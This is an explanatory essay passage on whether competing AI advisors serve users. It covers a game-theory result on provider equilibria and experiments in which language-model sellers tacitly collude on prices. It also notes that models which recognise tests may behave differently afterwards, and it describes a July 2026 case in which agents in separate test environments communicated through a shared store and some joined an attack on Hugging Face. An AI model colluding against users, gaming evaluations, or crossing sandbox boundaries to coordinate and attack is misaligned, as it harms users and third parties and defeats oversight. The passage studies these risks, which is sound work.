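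In the simplest version of the game, each provider commits to a way of answering. The user evaluates all of them and relies only on the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning that no provider can gain if it alone changes its behaviour, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then switch to behaving like a perfectly aligned AI, and the user would choose it. In an equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities does not rise. But this average differs from the user's utility by at most ε, apart from the constant c, so it would have to rise if the user gained more than 2ε from the switch.

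Advisors with a common goal break the condition. Suppose all eight models share the user's values, except that each values the same action 0.3 more than the user does. Every weighted average contains this bias, even if more models with the same bias are added, so the smallest possible ε is 0.15. The theorem's bound on the user's loss is then 0.3 per decision, or 3,000 over 10,000 decisions, as in the example where every model held back.

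The definition of equilibrium also does not rule out a cartel. It requires only that no provider could gain by changing its behaviour alone, in a game where the providers choose once. If they interact repeatedly, they could punish a provider that serves the user too well, and the threat might deter all of them from doing so. Collina and colleagues note that models with more memory between conversations may require a different theory. The theorem also assumes that a provider keeps to its chosen behaviour after the user has evaluated it, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently afterwards.

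Their experiments mostly test the condition on goals. In one, a language model with a fixed prompt played the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, while 100 other versions of the prompt played the AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs had about 52% less error than the best single AI. When the AIs instead tried to match average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. Equal weights did badly, and on the films they were worse than the best single AI. The combinations also did better than individual models at matching people's answers to opinion polls.

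These results suggest that the independent errors of many models can partly cancel out. But most of the AIs were versions of one model with different prompts, and none was trying to influence the user. The researchers also simulated the competition with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and adding a second provider usually brought a large improvement. The simulations covered only equilibria, so they did not test whether the providers could form a cartel.

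### Do language models coordinate unprompted?

Price-setting is a good test of whether models will hold back together, because every seller does well if all prices stay high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. The prompt told each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate, but they saw all four firms' prices from the last 20 rounds.

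Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Fully competitive firms would charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round, while firms in a perfect cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. If one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the cartel price, it would earn 0.34 in that round, and the others' earnings would fall to 0.08 each.

The table shows what share of a perfect cartel's extra profit the four firms captured when they all used the same model. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as possible.

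| Model running all four firms | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT firms did not compete either. Their prices drifted above the cartel price and never settled, which drove customers away.

Using models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as single-model markets. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to make a market more collusive. A team that picks its eight advisors from different companies cannot assume that they will compete.

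A buyer in such a market could use Hedge to choose among the four sellers. If they all charged 2.05, the buyer would have no regret but would still pay 0.72 more per unit than in a competitive market. The parallel with advice is imperfect because these models were told to make a profit and could see that high prices were profitable. Lee notes that researchers disagree about whether high prices in such experiments come from coordination or from a failure to try lower ones, though the buyer is worse off in either case.

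Instructions can make collusion more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), sellers with default prompts had less stable prices, and their collusion showed up only in aggregate figures. After an automatic process optimised the prompts for profit, the sellers' collusion was more stable and continued in test markets that the process had not used.

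Models may also cooperate without knowing that they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation that neither could finish alone. Two more agents had unrelated tasks. All four shared one notebook, but the prompt presented it to each agent as its own workspace, and none was told that other agents existed.

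Two agents each had half of a calculation and shared a notebook. In 49 of 50 runs, both found the other's result there and gave the correct answer. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private notebook, none of the 50 runs succeeded in either version. The result also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's notes in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50.

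The agents were only trying to finish their tasks, and Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate. But they describe a more serious case from July 2026, in which agents in supposedly separate OpenAI test environments found each other through a shared software store. According to an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating and logging any storage that agents share. This would remove one way for a committee of advisors to coordinate, although the sellers in Lee's experiment coordinated using only a list of past prices.
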